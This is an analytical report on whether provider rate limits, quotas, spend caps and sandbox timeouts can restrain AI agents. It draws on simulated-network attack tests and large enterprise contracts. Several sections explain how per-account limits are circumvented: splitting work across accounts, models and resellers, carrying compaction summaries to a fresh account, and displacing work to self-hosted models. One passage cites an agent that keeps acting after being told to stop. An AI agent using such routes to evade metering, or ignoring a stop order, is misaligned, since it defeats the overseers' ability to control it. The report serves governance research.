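# How far provider-side compute limits reach: large contracts, open weights, self-hosting and developers' internal use

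## What are provider-side compute limits, and where do they act?

Provider-side compute limits are caps on how much computation a customer can use from a company that sells access to AI models. The provider enforces them on its own systems, mainly through rate limits, quotas, spend caps and sandbox timeouts. Companies use them mainly to control costs and share scarce hardware among customers. Some writers on AI governance now also propose them as a safety measure, because an AI agent needs a continuous supply of computation and whoever supplies it can slow or stop the agent. This works only if the supplier measures the agent's use and sets the limit low enough to restrict it.

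A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and providers meter and bill its use by the token. Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model, as opposed to training it. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, uses a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and chooses again. The program usually reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. The provider runs the model and sells access to it, but may not have developed it.

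### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides such an agent into a session (the log of everything that has happened so far), a harness (the loop that calls the model and passes on its tool calls) and a sandbox (the environment in which the model runs code and edits files). The programmer can run the harness on their own machine. Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK*, a guide for customers who do this, describes every running agent as a long-lived process with its own shell, working directory and session files.

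The harness combines the instructions, tool definitions and history into one request and sends it with a key that identifies the paying organization. The provider first counts usage when it receives this request. Anthropic estimates the input tokens at the start and corrects the estimate while the request runs. OpenAI counts the larger of the request's estimated size and the maximum output the program has asked for. If the organization has too little allowance left, the provider refuses the request with status code 429, the standard web code for "too many requests", and the model produces nothing.

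A request that gets through goes to a particular machine. OpenAI picks the machine by current load and a hash of the request's opening tokens, so requests with the same opening tend to reach a machine that still has earlier work on it in memory. The chips process the input into intermediate values, which the model refers back to as it generates the output. The provider counts the output tokens too, and returns the answer with a usage record. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, found such per-request accounting in production at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business AWS.

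If the answer contains a tool call, the harness has it carried out in the sandbox, adds the result to the history and sends the whole history again. A single task can take hundreds of these rounds. Microsoft, in a post on TokenOps, its tool for capping the cost of agent runs, gives a formula for what they add up to. In symbols, a run of *n* calls costs

C = Σ (aᵢ·p + bᵢ·q), summed over i = 1 … n, with n = depth × breadth

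where aᵢ and bᵢ are the input and output tokens of call i, p and q are their prices, depth is the number of steps in sequence and breadth is the number of sub-agents at work in parallel. A per-minute limit bears mostly on breadth, since a single loop has to wait for each answer before it can make its next call. A monthly limit bears on the total.

### The four kinds of limit

A rate limit caps requests and tokens per minute, for each organization and each model or group of models. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the allowance refills continuously, so a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second. Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict how fast traffic can grow. Anthropic lets an organization exceed its recent peak by only a fixed step each minute, while OpenAI's *Rate limits* advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to add no more than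 50% every 15 minutes. These limits delay an agent's work. A refused request usually returns a header with the number of seconds to wait, and the companies' own software libraries wait and retry automatically, so the model may never receive any sign of the refusal. At OpenAI, failed requests also use up the per-minute allowance, so a badly written harness can lengthen the delay.

A quota is the total that an account may hold or use at its tier, which rises with the customer's history. OpenAI promotes an organization automatically when its total credit purchases reach $5, $100 and $500. Anthropic assigns tiers based on usage history and account standing, and may start a new organization in an Evaluation tier with limits below the standard ones. The tier sets both the per-minute limits and the amount of work that can wait in a queue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's queue limit as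 3 million tokens at the lowest paid tier and 15 billion at the highest. Once the queue is full, a program can't add more work until earlier jobs finish.

A spend cap is a ceiling in money, usually for a calendar month. OpenAI calls the monthly cap it assigns to each tier a "usage limit" and reserves "spend limit" for ceilings that customers set themselves. Waiting a few seconds does not help once a customer reaches a cap. Anthropic refuses every request until the first day of the next month unless the customer obtains a higher limit, and OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* gives each billing problem its own error code so that programs do not keep retrying. OpenAI's *Spend limits* warns that usage can slightly exceed a customer-set ceiling while the system updates.

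The table gives the published standard values around the start of December 2026.

| Provider, model and tier | Requests a minute | Tokens a minute | Monthly ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5, Start | 4,000 | 2 million input, 400,000 output | $500 |
| Same, Build | 10,000 | 5 million input, 1 million output | $1,000 |
| Same, Scale | 13,000 | 10 million input, 2 million output | $200,000 |
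| OpenAI, Astra models, Build | 5,000 | 1 million | $500 |
| Same, Launch | 10,000 | 4 million | $5,000 |
| Same, Grow | 15,000 | 40 million | $200,000 |

Limits also differ by model. Claude Fable 5.2's token allowance on the Start tier is a quarter of Opus 5.5's, while OpenAI allows up to 180 million tokens a minute for its Luna models on Grow. Google's ceilings for its Gemini models were of similar magnitude in spring 2026. Google capped monthly bills at $250 on its first paid tier, $2,000 on its second and $20,000 to $100,000 or more on its third. It also limited spending in any ten-minute period to $10, $50 and $200 respectively, an unusual combination of rate limit and spend cap.

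The monthly spending ceiling restricts sustained use much more tightly than the per-minute limits, which govern bursts. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens at the standard rate. A customer on the Build tier who sent uncached input at the full permitted speed would spend $10 a minute and reach the $500 monthly ceiling in 50 minutes. On the Grow tier, a customer doing the same would spend $400 a minute and reach the $200,000 ceiling in a little over eight hours.

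Cached tokens make companies' limits harder to compare. Because an agent resends its history at every step, most of its input is text that the provider has already processed, and the provider can reuse the stored intermediate values at a lower price. Anthropic leaves these cache reads out of the per-minute count for input. In its example, an organization with a limit of 2 million input tokens and a cache hit rate of 80% can process 10 million a minute. OpenAI counts cached tokens in full. It describes an example deployment in which an agent with long instructions and frequent tool calls reached a hit rate above 90%. At a 90% hit rate, an agent could process about 20 million input tokens a minute on Anthropic's lowest standard tier and at most 1 million on OpenAI's lowest paid tier, although the two published limits differ only by a factor of two. Other sellers have their own conventions.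 On Amazon's Bedrock service, every output token uses up ten tokens of quota, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*.

The sandbox timeout is measured in hours, not tokens or money, and it limits the agent's workspace without affecting access to the model. Vercel, a cloud company, lets a sandbox session on its Pro and Enterprise plans run for up to 24 hours. E2B, which specializes in sandboxes for agents, allows 24 hours on its Pro plan and one hour on its Hobby plan, according to *The E2B session limit (and what happens to agent state)* by Blaxel, a competitor. By default, E2B destroys the sandbox when time is up, and the agent loses its files, installed software and running processes. Of the four limits, this one disrupts an unprepared agent most, but it is among the easiest to plan for. Pausing an E2B sandbox preserves its state and resets the time limit, and Vercel offers snapshots that carry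 a workspace from one session to the next. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* says customers can use a sandbox in Anthropic's cloud or one on their own infrastructure. In the latter case, the customer or the company hosting the sandbox decides how long it lasts.

### What the limits are for

Anthropic says its limits are meant to mitigate misuse, manage capacity, prevent accidental overspending and share resources fairly. OpenAI gives much the same reasons. Both mention "abuse", but OpenAI's example is a malicious actor who floods the API to overload it, which endangers the service rather than the outside world. Anthropic's low starting limits for new organizations are closer to a safety measure because they restrict customers it doesn't yet know, though their stated aim is to prevent fraud and abuse in general. OpenAI goes further in its advice to businesses that build on its models.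 It says they should cap each of their own users to guard against automated, high-volume misuse, and consider manually reviewing anyone who exceeds the cap.

Customers move up the tiers mostly through their record of use and payment. For example, someone who has bought $500 of credit from OpenAI qualifies for a limit of $200,000 a month. Such a record is a suitable basis for a credit limit, but it has little to do with what the customer's agents are doing.

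The case for using these limits as a safety measure starts from a gap in regulation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and Ansari points out that this threshold, like its American and British counterparts, does not cover inference. But a model can also gain capability after training, through longer reasoning, repeated attempts at a problem or a better harness. Ansari therefore lists twenty mechanisms that act at the point of use. One of the seven enforcement mechanisms is "rate limiting as governance primitive", which means capping each caller's throughput to control use. Ansari rates it "currently deployable", the highest of four grades of readiness, and finds it in use at all three companies whose documentation the survey examined most closely.

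The grade means only that the technical machinery is in commercial use. Ansari assesses separately how well each mechanism holds up against different adversaries. The ratings also rest on evidence from commercial providers, and Ansari treats open-weight models and consumer hardware as gaps in their coverage. Still, most of the parts for a safety cap already exist: the meter, the link between a request and an account, and the ability to refuse requests. The method for setting the cap would have to change. A safety cap would have to depend on the model's capability, the customer's identity or the nature of the work, and none of the published schedules does this beyond giving different models different allowances and restricting new accounts.

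### When a limit binds

A limit binds if it stops or slows something that the user would otherwise have done. For that to happen, three conditions have to hold together:

- The agent's requests pass through a meter.
- Whoever holds the meter sets the limit below what the user wants.
- The user cannot split the work into portions that each fit under a limit, or take it elsewhere.

A provider-side compute limit works only if the provider can meter use. When a model runs on the user's own computer, no provider receives the requests, so none can count or refuse them.

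Providers have commercial reasons to set their limits high enough not to constrain paying customers. OpenAI raises them automatically. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* invites customers to request higher limits once they use half of their current ones. Organizations on Anthropic's Custom tier negotiate their limits with an account team and have no monthly spend cap.

Providers count usage by organization, which blocks the simplest way to split usage and get around a limit, creating extra keys. Customers can still split work across models, batch processing and sellers. An organization on Anthropic's Start tier has separate allowances of 2 million input tokens a minute for each of Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and another allowance for batch work. Buying the same model from a second seller can also give a customer a separate limit. GPT-6 Astra, for example,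 is sold both by OpenAI and through Bedrock, where quotas apply to the customer's AWS account. The developer sometimes still controls the limits when another company resells its models. AWS's *Rate limits and quotas* states that Anthropic manages the limits on its Claude Platform on AWS.

While testing TokenOps, Microsoft's engineers gave one run a budget of $2 and divided the work between two agents in separate processes. Each process kept its own count, starting from zero, so the agents could have spent $4 together while passing every check. The engineers fixed this by making both agents write to one shared ledger, which was possible because they controlled both agents. Microsoft notes that a gateway that counts by key cannot identify calls under several keys or to several providers as part of the same run. Nothing in the published limits of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google connects one company's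 count to another's.

### Five channels

Agents get their compute by one of five routes, which differ in who meters their use. In the table below, an open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware.

| Channel | What it covers | Who holds the meter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts | Customers on a provider's published tiers | The provider |
| Large contracts | Customers with negotiated terms | The provider, at a level agreed with the customer |
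| Hosted open weights | Open-weight models that a company serves through its own API | The hosting company, which need not have developed the model |
| Self-hosting | Models on hardware that the user owns or rents | No model provider; the user can install a meter |
| Internal use | A developer's own use of its models, released or unreleased, for research, engineering and testing | The developer, which is also the user |

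Companies that host open-weight models can also limit their customers' use. For example, OpenAI developed the gpt-oss models and released their weights. Groq, a separate company, serves these models to its own customers under its own rate limits, which exclude cached tokens. A customer who reaches Groq's limit can use the same model through another host or download it.

One project can use several channels at once. For example, a harness might send its hardest steps to a closed model under an ordinary account and its routine steps to a model on a rented machine. The provider's meter would then record only part of the run. In this report, "displacement" means the movement of work from a channel with a limit to one without it.

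## How much compute does a dangerous agent task need?

A compute limit prevents harm only if the harmful task needs more compute than the limit allows. The most detailed measurements come from cybersecurity, where researchers can build a mock company network, let an agent attack it, and record how far the agent gets as it uses more tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has done this with budgets of up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

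### The simulated networks

AISI's best-known test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines split into four separate sections (subnets). The agent starts with access to the network and works from Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. It has to steal data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps in sequence, including stealing passwords, moving from one machine to the next and taking programs apart to see how they work. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

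In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that by July the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps within the same budget.

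AISI's *More compute, more capability* says that no model completed The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. The network in that test had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Attacking a well-defended network could take more tokens, or the agent could fail whatever its budget.

AISI has since built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

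These results probably make a real attack look easier than it is. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had automated protection but no security staff, and a mistake in the router's configuration gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into the harder network with fewer tokens than AISI had allowed for the easier one in April.

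### How success grows with the budget

AISI also has a suite of narrower tasks, in which the agent must find and exploit a weakness in one system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that success on these tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. If *B* is the budget, the success rate is approximately

s(B) = a + b · log₂ B

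so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, *b*. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each is worth 5.4 points. On this curve, a limit that halved the 50 million budget would lower the attacker's success rate only from 30% to about 25%. A limit that cut it to a tenth would still leave about 12%. A limit therefore has to be far below what the attacker wants before it makes much difference, unless the task has a minimum budget, as The Last Ones seems to.

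The minimum compute tends to be higher for longer tasks. For each of 289 cyber and software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. The tokens required grew as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. In AISI's round figures, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task and billions for a week's work. The last figure looks high for a 40-hour week, since even an exponent of 1 would mean only 40 times as many tokens as an hour's task. AISI also warns that individual tasks vary widely around the trend.

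The best argument for limits as a safety measure is that longer attacks need more compute, so a tight limit would cut off the longest ones first. AISI estimates the length of narrow cyber task that a leading model can complete 80% of the time. On its fitted trend, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases that length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. On that trend, a provider that could hold an attacker to 2.5 million tokens would prevent most of the gain from a larger budget.

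But the newest models in that data had already moved beyond the trend. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's narrow tasks of more than eight hours on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. Newer models also need fewer tokens for a given task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on 71 of these tasks. Its regression implies that, on solvable tasks of average difficulty, the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest. A provider would have to keep lowering its token limit to maintain the limit's effect.

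It is less clear where the gains level off. AISI's April results for Mythos Preview were still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues, who tested the newer version, measured the slope at the end of each curve as

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

where *y* is the score and *cap* the largest budget tested. They treated a curve as flat if *g* was below one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. By this measure, three of five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had flattened at a low score and the newer Mythos Preview at a high one. Each curve rests on only five runs, so it would be unwise to read much into the exact point at which one flattens. On the narrow tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million.

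Outside cybersecurity, the effect of a larger token budget depends on the task. On twelve problems from FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points across six models, though the gain varied widely between them. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. AISI suggests that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. If so, token limits would do little against harms that depend on a few good answers, such as dangerous technical advice, and would matter more for work that requires long trial and error.

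### From a rate limit to a finished task

An account limited to 30,000 input tokens a minute, far below the standard allowances of Anthropic and OpenAI, can process 43.2 million a day (30,000 × 1,440), so 100 million take about 2.3 days. At 10 million a minute, the input allowance for Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's Scale tier, the same 100 million take ten minutes.

The table applies the same arithmetic to other tasks. McFadyen and colleagues estimated how many tokens agents use by the time they reach the usual time or turn limits on the two public coding tests, TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software). In MirrorCode, a test by the research organization Epoch AI, agents rebuild existing programs from scratch.

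| Task | Tokens per attempt | At 30,000 a minute | At 10 million a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench, usual budgets | 0.93–7.3 million | 31 minutes to 4.1 hours | Under 1 minute |
| SWE-Bench Pro, usual budgets | 0.47–16 million | 16 minutes to 8.9 hours | Under 2 minutes |
| Narrow cyber task, AISI's low budget | 2.5 million | 1.4 hours | 15 seconds |
| The Last Ones, smallest sufficient budget | 30 million | 16.7 hours | 3 minutes |
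| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run | 73.1 million | 40.6 hours | 7 minutes |
| The Last Ones, full budget | 100 million | 2.3 days | 10 minutes |
| MirrorCode, largest run | 1 billion | 23 days | 1.7 hours |

These times assume that every token counts as input against the limit, that the agent uses its full allowance every minute and that it has only one account. None of these assumptions is quite realistic. Caching makes the biggest difference. If 90% of the tokens are cache reads and the provider leaves these out of its count, as Anthropic does, only 10 million of the 100 million tokens count against the limit. The lower limit then delays the task by at most 5.6 hours instead of 2.3 days. A separate limit on output could slow an agent that writes a lot. A second account would halve the time if the work can be divided.

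A limit's effect also depends on how fast the agent uses tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy averaged about 79,000 tokens a minute, because the agent had to wait for each answer and for its tools. A limit of 10 million a minute is more than 100 times higher and would never have affected it. A limit of 30,000 a minute that counted every token would have lengthened the run from 15.4 hours to 40.6, slightly less than GPT-6 Astra took without such a limit.

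A per-minute limit can slow a task, but it doesn't cap the total number of tokens the task uses. At *r* tokens a minute, a task of *B* tokens takes at least *B/r* minutes, and an attacker willing to wait that long can finish it. The limit caps the total only if something else ends the attempt, such as a stolen password expiring or the provider closing the account.

A monthly spend cap does limit the total. At $168 a run, a $500 cap allows two complete runs against Zero Energy and nearly all of a third, and a $200,000 cap allows about 1,190. The number of tokens a cap allows depends heavily on the model's price. A 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, but an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that got less far. To prevent even one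 full-length attempt with Opus, a provider would have to set the monthly cap below about $85.

### Can short runs replace a long one?

An attacker who cannot get 100 million tokens from one account might try ten accounts with 10 million each. If the runs are independent and each has a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

On the figures in AISI's illustration, splitting the work into shorter runs looks much better for the attacker. Twenty-five runs of 2 million tokens, each with a 5% chance of success, would give a 72% chance of at least one success, while a single run of 50 million tokens would give 30%.

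That calculation is right only if the agent has a 5% chance of success on the particular task in question. The 5% could instead be an average over many tasks, of which the agent solves 5% every time and the rest never. Repeating a failed task would then achieve nothing. The Last Ones looks more like the second case, at least for the models AISI had tested when it reported the minimum of 30 million tokens. Ten fresh attempts with 10 million tokens each would all have run out of tokens before the end.

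McFadyen and colleagues tested the trade-off on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity by dividing a fixed total of tokens among one, two, five or ten runs. Ten short runs overtook one long run at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, but only at 5 to 10 million on TerminalBench and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Splitting also helped newer models less, because they made better use of one long run. The researchers didn't repeat this analysis for the cyber tests. Short independent runs are probably a poor substitute for a long run in network attacks too, because, as in the coding tasks, each step changes the state of a system and later steps build on it.

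Short runs can build on each other, however. In its long attempts, AISI uses compaction, which replaces older parts of the agent's history with a summary when the history gets too long for the model to read at once. A run of 100 million tokens is therefore a chain of much shorter stretches, connected by summaries and by the changes the agent has made to the target. An attacker who keeps the summary, the files and the stolen passwords could continue under another account or with another model. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports a similar case from its tests, in which one model built on progress a different model had made earlier on the same system, which saved time and money.

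So a limit on each account does not amount to a limit on each attack, unless the provider can link the accounts.

### Would a tight limit stop ordinary work?

A per-task limit low enough to stop attacks would disrupt legitimate customers less than one might expect. The usual budgets on the two coding tests go up to 16 million tokens, and raising SWE-Bench Pro's budget from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points to the score. A limit of 25 million tokens per task, for example, would have prevented every completion of The Last Ones that AISI had recorded by then, while leaving nearly all of this coding work unaffected.

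Providers count usage by organization, though, not by task. Ten TerminalBench tasks at the top of the usual range together use 73 million tokens, almost exactly as many as GPT-6.2 Astra's median break-in at Zero Energy. A small software company could easily use that many in a day. The provider could ask customers to label their tasks, but an attacker could label one attack as several tasks.

The ranges also overlap at both ends. Newer models can complete some difficult cyber tasks with less than 2.5 million tokens, well within the usual budget for a coding task. The largest MirrorCode run, on work that would take a human engineer weeks, used ten times the full budget for The Last Ones. Some legitimate customers also need to do exactly what attackers do. A security company that tested its own mock network as AISI did, with ten attempts of 100 million tokens each, could use a billion tokens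 on simulated attacks alone. I don't see a token count that separates these customers from attackers.

A tight limit could still deter people who are merely curious and slow others down. The delay is longer when agents are unreliable. An attacker who succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts needs 3.3 attempts on average. With 100 million tokens for each, that is up to 333 million tokens, or nearly eight days at 30,000 tokens a minute. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study of agents in several simulated networks, found that results varied a lot between runs and that agents struggled with long chains of steps after the first break-in. But this delay shrinks as models become more reliable, and both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run. An attacker who needs only one attempt pays $168, which is little for anyone who expects to profit from breaking into a company.

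Delay is more useful if the provider is monitoring for attacks. If it needs *D* minutes to notice an attack and close the account, a limit of *r* tokens a minute means the attacker can use at most *r × D* tokens before then. At 30,000 tokens a minute, an attacker would take 16.7 hours to use 30 million tokens, the smallest budget that sufficed for The Last Ones. At GPT-6.2 Astra's natural pace on Zero Energy, using the same number would take 6.3 hours. The limit would give the provider about ten extra hours, provided that cached tokens count toward it and the attacker has no other account ready.

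A slower attack also gives the targeted company more time to react. In March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considered current models' attacks noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). *AgentCyberRange* found that agents left warning signals when they faced defenses. Both assessments predate the Zero Energy results, and AISI had no security team watching that network, so nobody knows whether the newest models would have been caught in the extra hours. But a slower attack also spreads its alarms over a longer period, which could make them harder to connect.

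## Do the limits bind large customers?

Provider limits rarely stop a large customer from running the agents it wants to run. Under most large contracts the provider still counts every token, but it agrees the ceiling with the customer and has a commercial reason to set it high. The word "unlimited", which people often use for such access, can mean any of these:

- The customer has a high limit, and the provider still counts its requests and can refuse them.
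- The customer has paid for a fixed amount of computing capacity and can use all of it at any time.
- The customer has a closed model installed on an isolated network, where the provider receives no requests at all.

### Negotiated limits and priority service

Anthropic's published limits stop at the Scale tier, which is capped at $200,000 a month. For higher limits, Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* refers customers to the sales team, which arranges custom limits and committed capacity. According to *Priority Tier*, from the French developer Mistral, customers name the models they want and the traffic they expect, and Mistral then configures limits for each model. Extra capacity may require advance notice.

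A limit based on the customer's own forecast binds only if the forecast is too low. It could still catch a runaway agent that used many times the expected amount, but not a harmful task that fitted within the customer's normal traffic.

Priority service moves a customer up the queue but doesn't change how many tokens an agent may use. AWS charges a premium over the standard price for it, and *Amazon Bedrock service tiers* says that most models that support it generate output up to 25% faster. That would cut the time spent generating text by at most a fifth, so a long run would finish a little sooner.

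### Reserved capacity

A customer can also pay in advance for a certain throughput. OpenAI sells this for models older than GPT-5.6, in units that last at least 30 days (*Scale Tier for API Customers*). One unit for GPT-5.5 costs $750 a day and covers 50,000 tokens a minute, with output counted more heavily than input. Ten units would cost $225,000 for 30 days, slightly more than the highest standard monthly ceiling. They would cover up to 720 million input tokens a day, enough for seven full-budget attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network.

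OpenAI advertises this tier as "uncapped scale", because the units a customer buys are added to its rate limits. After signing an order form, the customer can add or remove units through its account, as OpenAI's *API Platform* explains.

For newer models, OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* measures capacity in dollars per minute. In its example, a customer reserves $2 a minute and uses $2.75, and OpenAI bills the extra 75 cents at the normal rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy, AISI's harder network, cost about 18 cents a minute. A reservation of $2 a minute would cover eleven such runs at once.

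These reservations guarantee a minimum amount of capacity but don't cap usage. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Reserved Tier available now for Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) describes the same arrangement on Amazon's service, where requests above the reserved amount move automatically to the pay-as-you-go tier and the customer's other limits apply again. OpenAI tells customers with reserved capacity, like its other customers, to slow down if their traffic grows too fast.

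Microsoft's version comes closer to a hardware limit. On Foundry, its platform for AI models, a customer can buy "provisioned throughput units", each a fixed amount of processing capacity that Microsoft reserves for that customer. When agents use all of it, further requests fail with a 429 error, unless the customer has chosen to send the overflow to a standard deployment. Mohanty (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, confirmed that there is no fixed monthly token cap. Cached input doesn't use up the capacity, just as it doesn't count toward Anthropic's rate limits.

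Microsoft also sets a quota on how many units each subscription can deploy. The quota is free and customers can apply for more, but a larger quota doesn't guarantee that their region has spare hardware. These shortages probably constrain large customers more often than safety decisions do. They affect a hospital's agents and an attacker's agents alike, and each customer decides how to divide its capacity among its own projects.

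Paying in advance also makes the bill less useful as a warning sign. Microsoft charges by the hour for deployed capacity, whether or not any requests arrive, and offers a discount for commitments of a month or a year. Someone who ran an unauthorized agent on idle capacity at night would add nothing to the bill, so the customer would have to monitor traffic to notice.

These documents list prices and ceilings but not how much any customer actually uses. The calculations above show what a contract would permit, but a large customer may use much less.

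### Buying through a cloud company

When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, the developer and the cloud company divide control. AWS applies its own token quotas on Amazon Bedrock, according to its *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*. A customer that also has an account on Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic manages the limits, can use the same model through both services, with usage counted separately on each.

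Developers' access to customers' prompts and answers also varies. AWS says that under one Bedrock setting it may keep prompts and answers to prevent abuse but does not pass them to the model's developer. Under another setting it shares them with the developer, and some models are available only with that setting. A developer can therefore keep some oversight of models that another company sells if its terms require this sharing.

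A government region of a commercial cloud is still a metered service. AWS sells reserved capacity for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in GovCloud, its region for US government work, and bills for it monthly (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Reserved Tier available now for Claude Sonnet 4.5*, 2026). Customers there have special hosting, but their requests still go to AWS.

### Isolated installations

When a closed model is installed in a disconnected data center or on a classified network, requests never leave that network, so the developer cannot count, read or refuse them from outside. Whoever operates the installation controls the metering. This could be the customer, a contractor or a cloud company with the necessary security clearance.

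The developer can write a usage limit into the contract, but it would have to rely on the operator's reports to know whether the customer complied. It could build a meter or an expiry date into the software before delivery. Without one, its main sanctions are withholding updates and refusing to renew the contract, neither of which stops an agent that is already running.

A government that deploys a model itself is the deployer as well as the user. None of the twenty governance mechanisms in Ansari's survey was rated adequate against a highly capable state in that position. Supervision therefore has to come from inside the government, where the controls may be stricter than those on any commercial account.

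| Arrangement | Who meters use | Who sets the ceiling | Who can see the content | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated limits | Provider | Provider and customer, by agreement | Provider, unless the contract restricts it | Provider |
| Reserved capacity | Provider | Customer, by how much it buys, within any quota | Same | Provider |
| Priority service | Provider | Unchanged | Same | Provider |
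| Purchase through a cloud company | Usually the cloud company, sometimes the developer | Whichever of them meters use | Cloud company; for some models, the developer too | Cloud company; for some models, the developer too |
| Isolated installation | Operator of the installation | Operator, up to the capacity of the hardware | Operator | Operator |

### What the provider can see

A provider that wants to limit only dangerous work has to know what the work is. Many large customers have contracts that restrict what the provider can learn about their work. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. With OpenAI's approval, customers can exclude nearly all their content from these logs. Under the stricter option, Zero Data Retention, OpenAI also doesn't store responses for later use on services that support the option. In return, the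 customer is responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies.

Under zero data retention, a provider still knows how much a customer uses and whether its safety classifiers, which are automated systems that detect harmful requests, flagged anything. OpenAI treats billing information and usage statistics separately from customer content, and Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results under its own version of the policy. But the provider loses most of its ability to read the content later.

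This loss matters more for agents than for single questions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) acknowledged that the company's existing checks for these customers judged each interaction separately, while some serious misuse is visible only across several. One of its examples is an agent that keeps acting after being told to stop. An agent usually resends its history with every request, so a single request may reveal a good part of a run. It won't reveal earlier material that a summary has replaced, or what other agents are doing in separate sessions.

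OpenAI's proposed remedy, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays in storage that the customer controls or encrypts. OpenAI's staff receive only a signal giving the type and severity of the risk. OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers when it made the announcement.

Anthropic was at first stricter with its most capable models. Its *Covered Models* requires Anthropic to keep prompts and answers from these models, including Claude Fable 5.2, for at least 30 days on every cloud that sells them. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that businesses objected because the rule made it hard to use the models with sensitive information. Anthropic now offers eligible customers an exemption for the Fable models until it introduces a monitoring system that can keep the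 data in the customer's own cloud. The headline overstates the change, because keeping data for 30 days remains the default. Anthropic can also withdraw the exemption, and its classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic.

### Is it true that caps don't bind enterprises?

The limits providers set today largely do not bind large customers. A large customer can negotiate a higher limit, reserve more capacity or buy from a second seller. Price and hardware supply constrain it more than the limits do.

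Providers can still limit large customers, because every request outside isolated networks passes through a system that can refuse it. Ansari found that Anthropic's procedures for enforcing its usage policy include throttling, suspending and terminating access. OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention for a specific customer and model when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and then keep and read content that its classifiers flag. But it must first notify the customer in writing, which could alert an employee who is misusing the model.

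Providers have good reasons to hesitate before using such powers. A large customer brings in a lot of revenue, may have built important systems on the model, and can often move to a competitor. OpenAI also promises 99.9% uptime on its Scale Tier, so it cannot slow that traffic casually. In its dispute over data retention, Anthropic imposed a safety condition that its customers disliked, then softened it within three months.

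A provider would be more likely to act on evidence of an attack than to set a low cap in advance for a customer that has done nothing wrong. For large contracts, the meter therefore probably improves safety mainly by providing evidence and letting the provider cut off access quickly.

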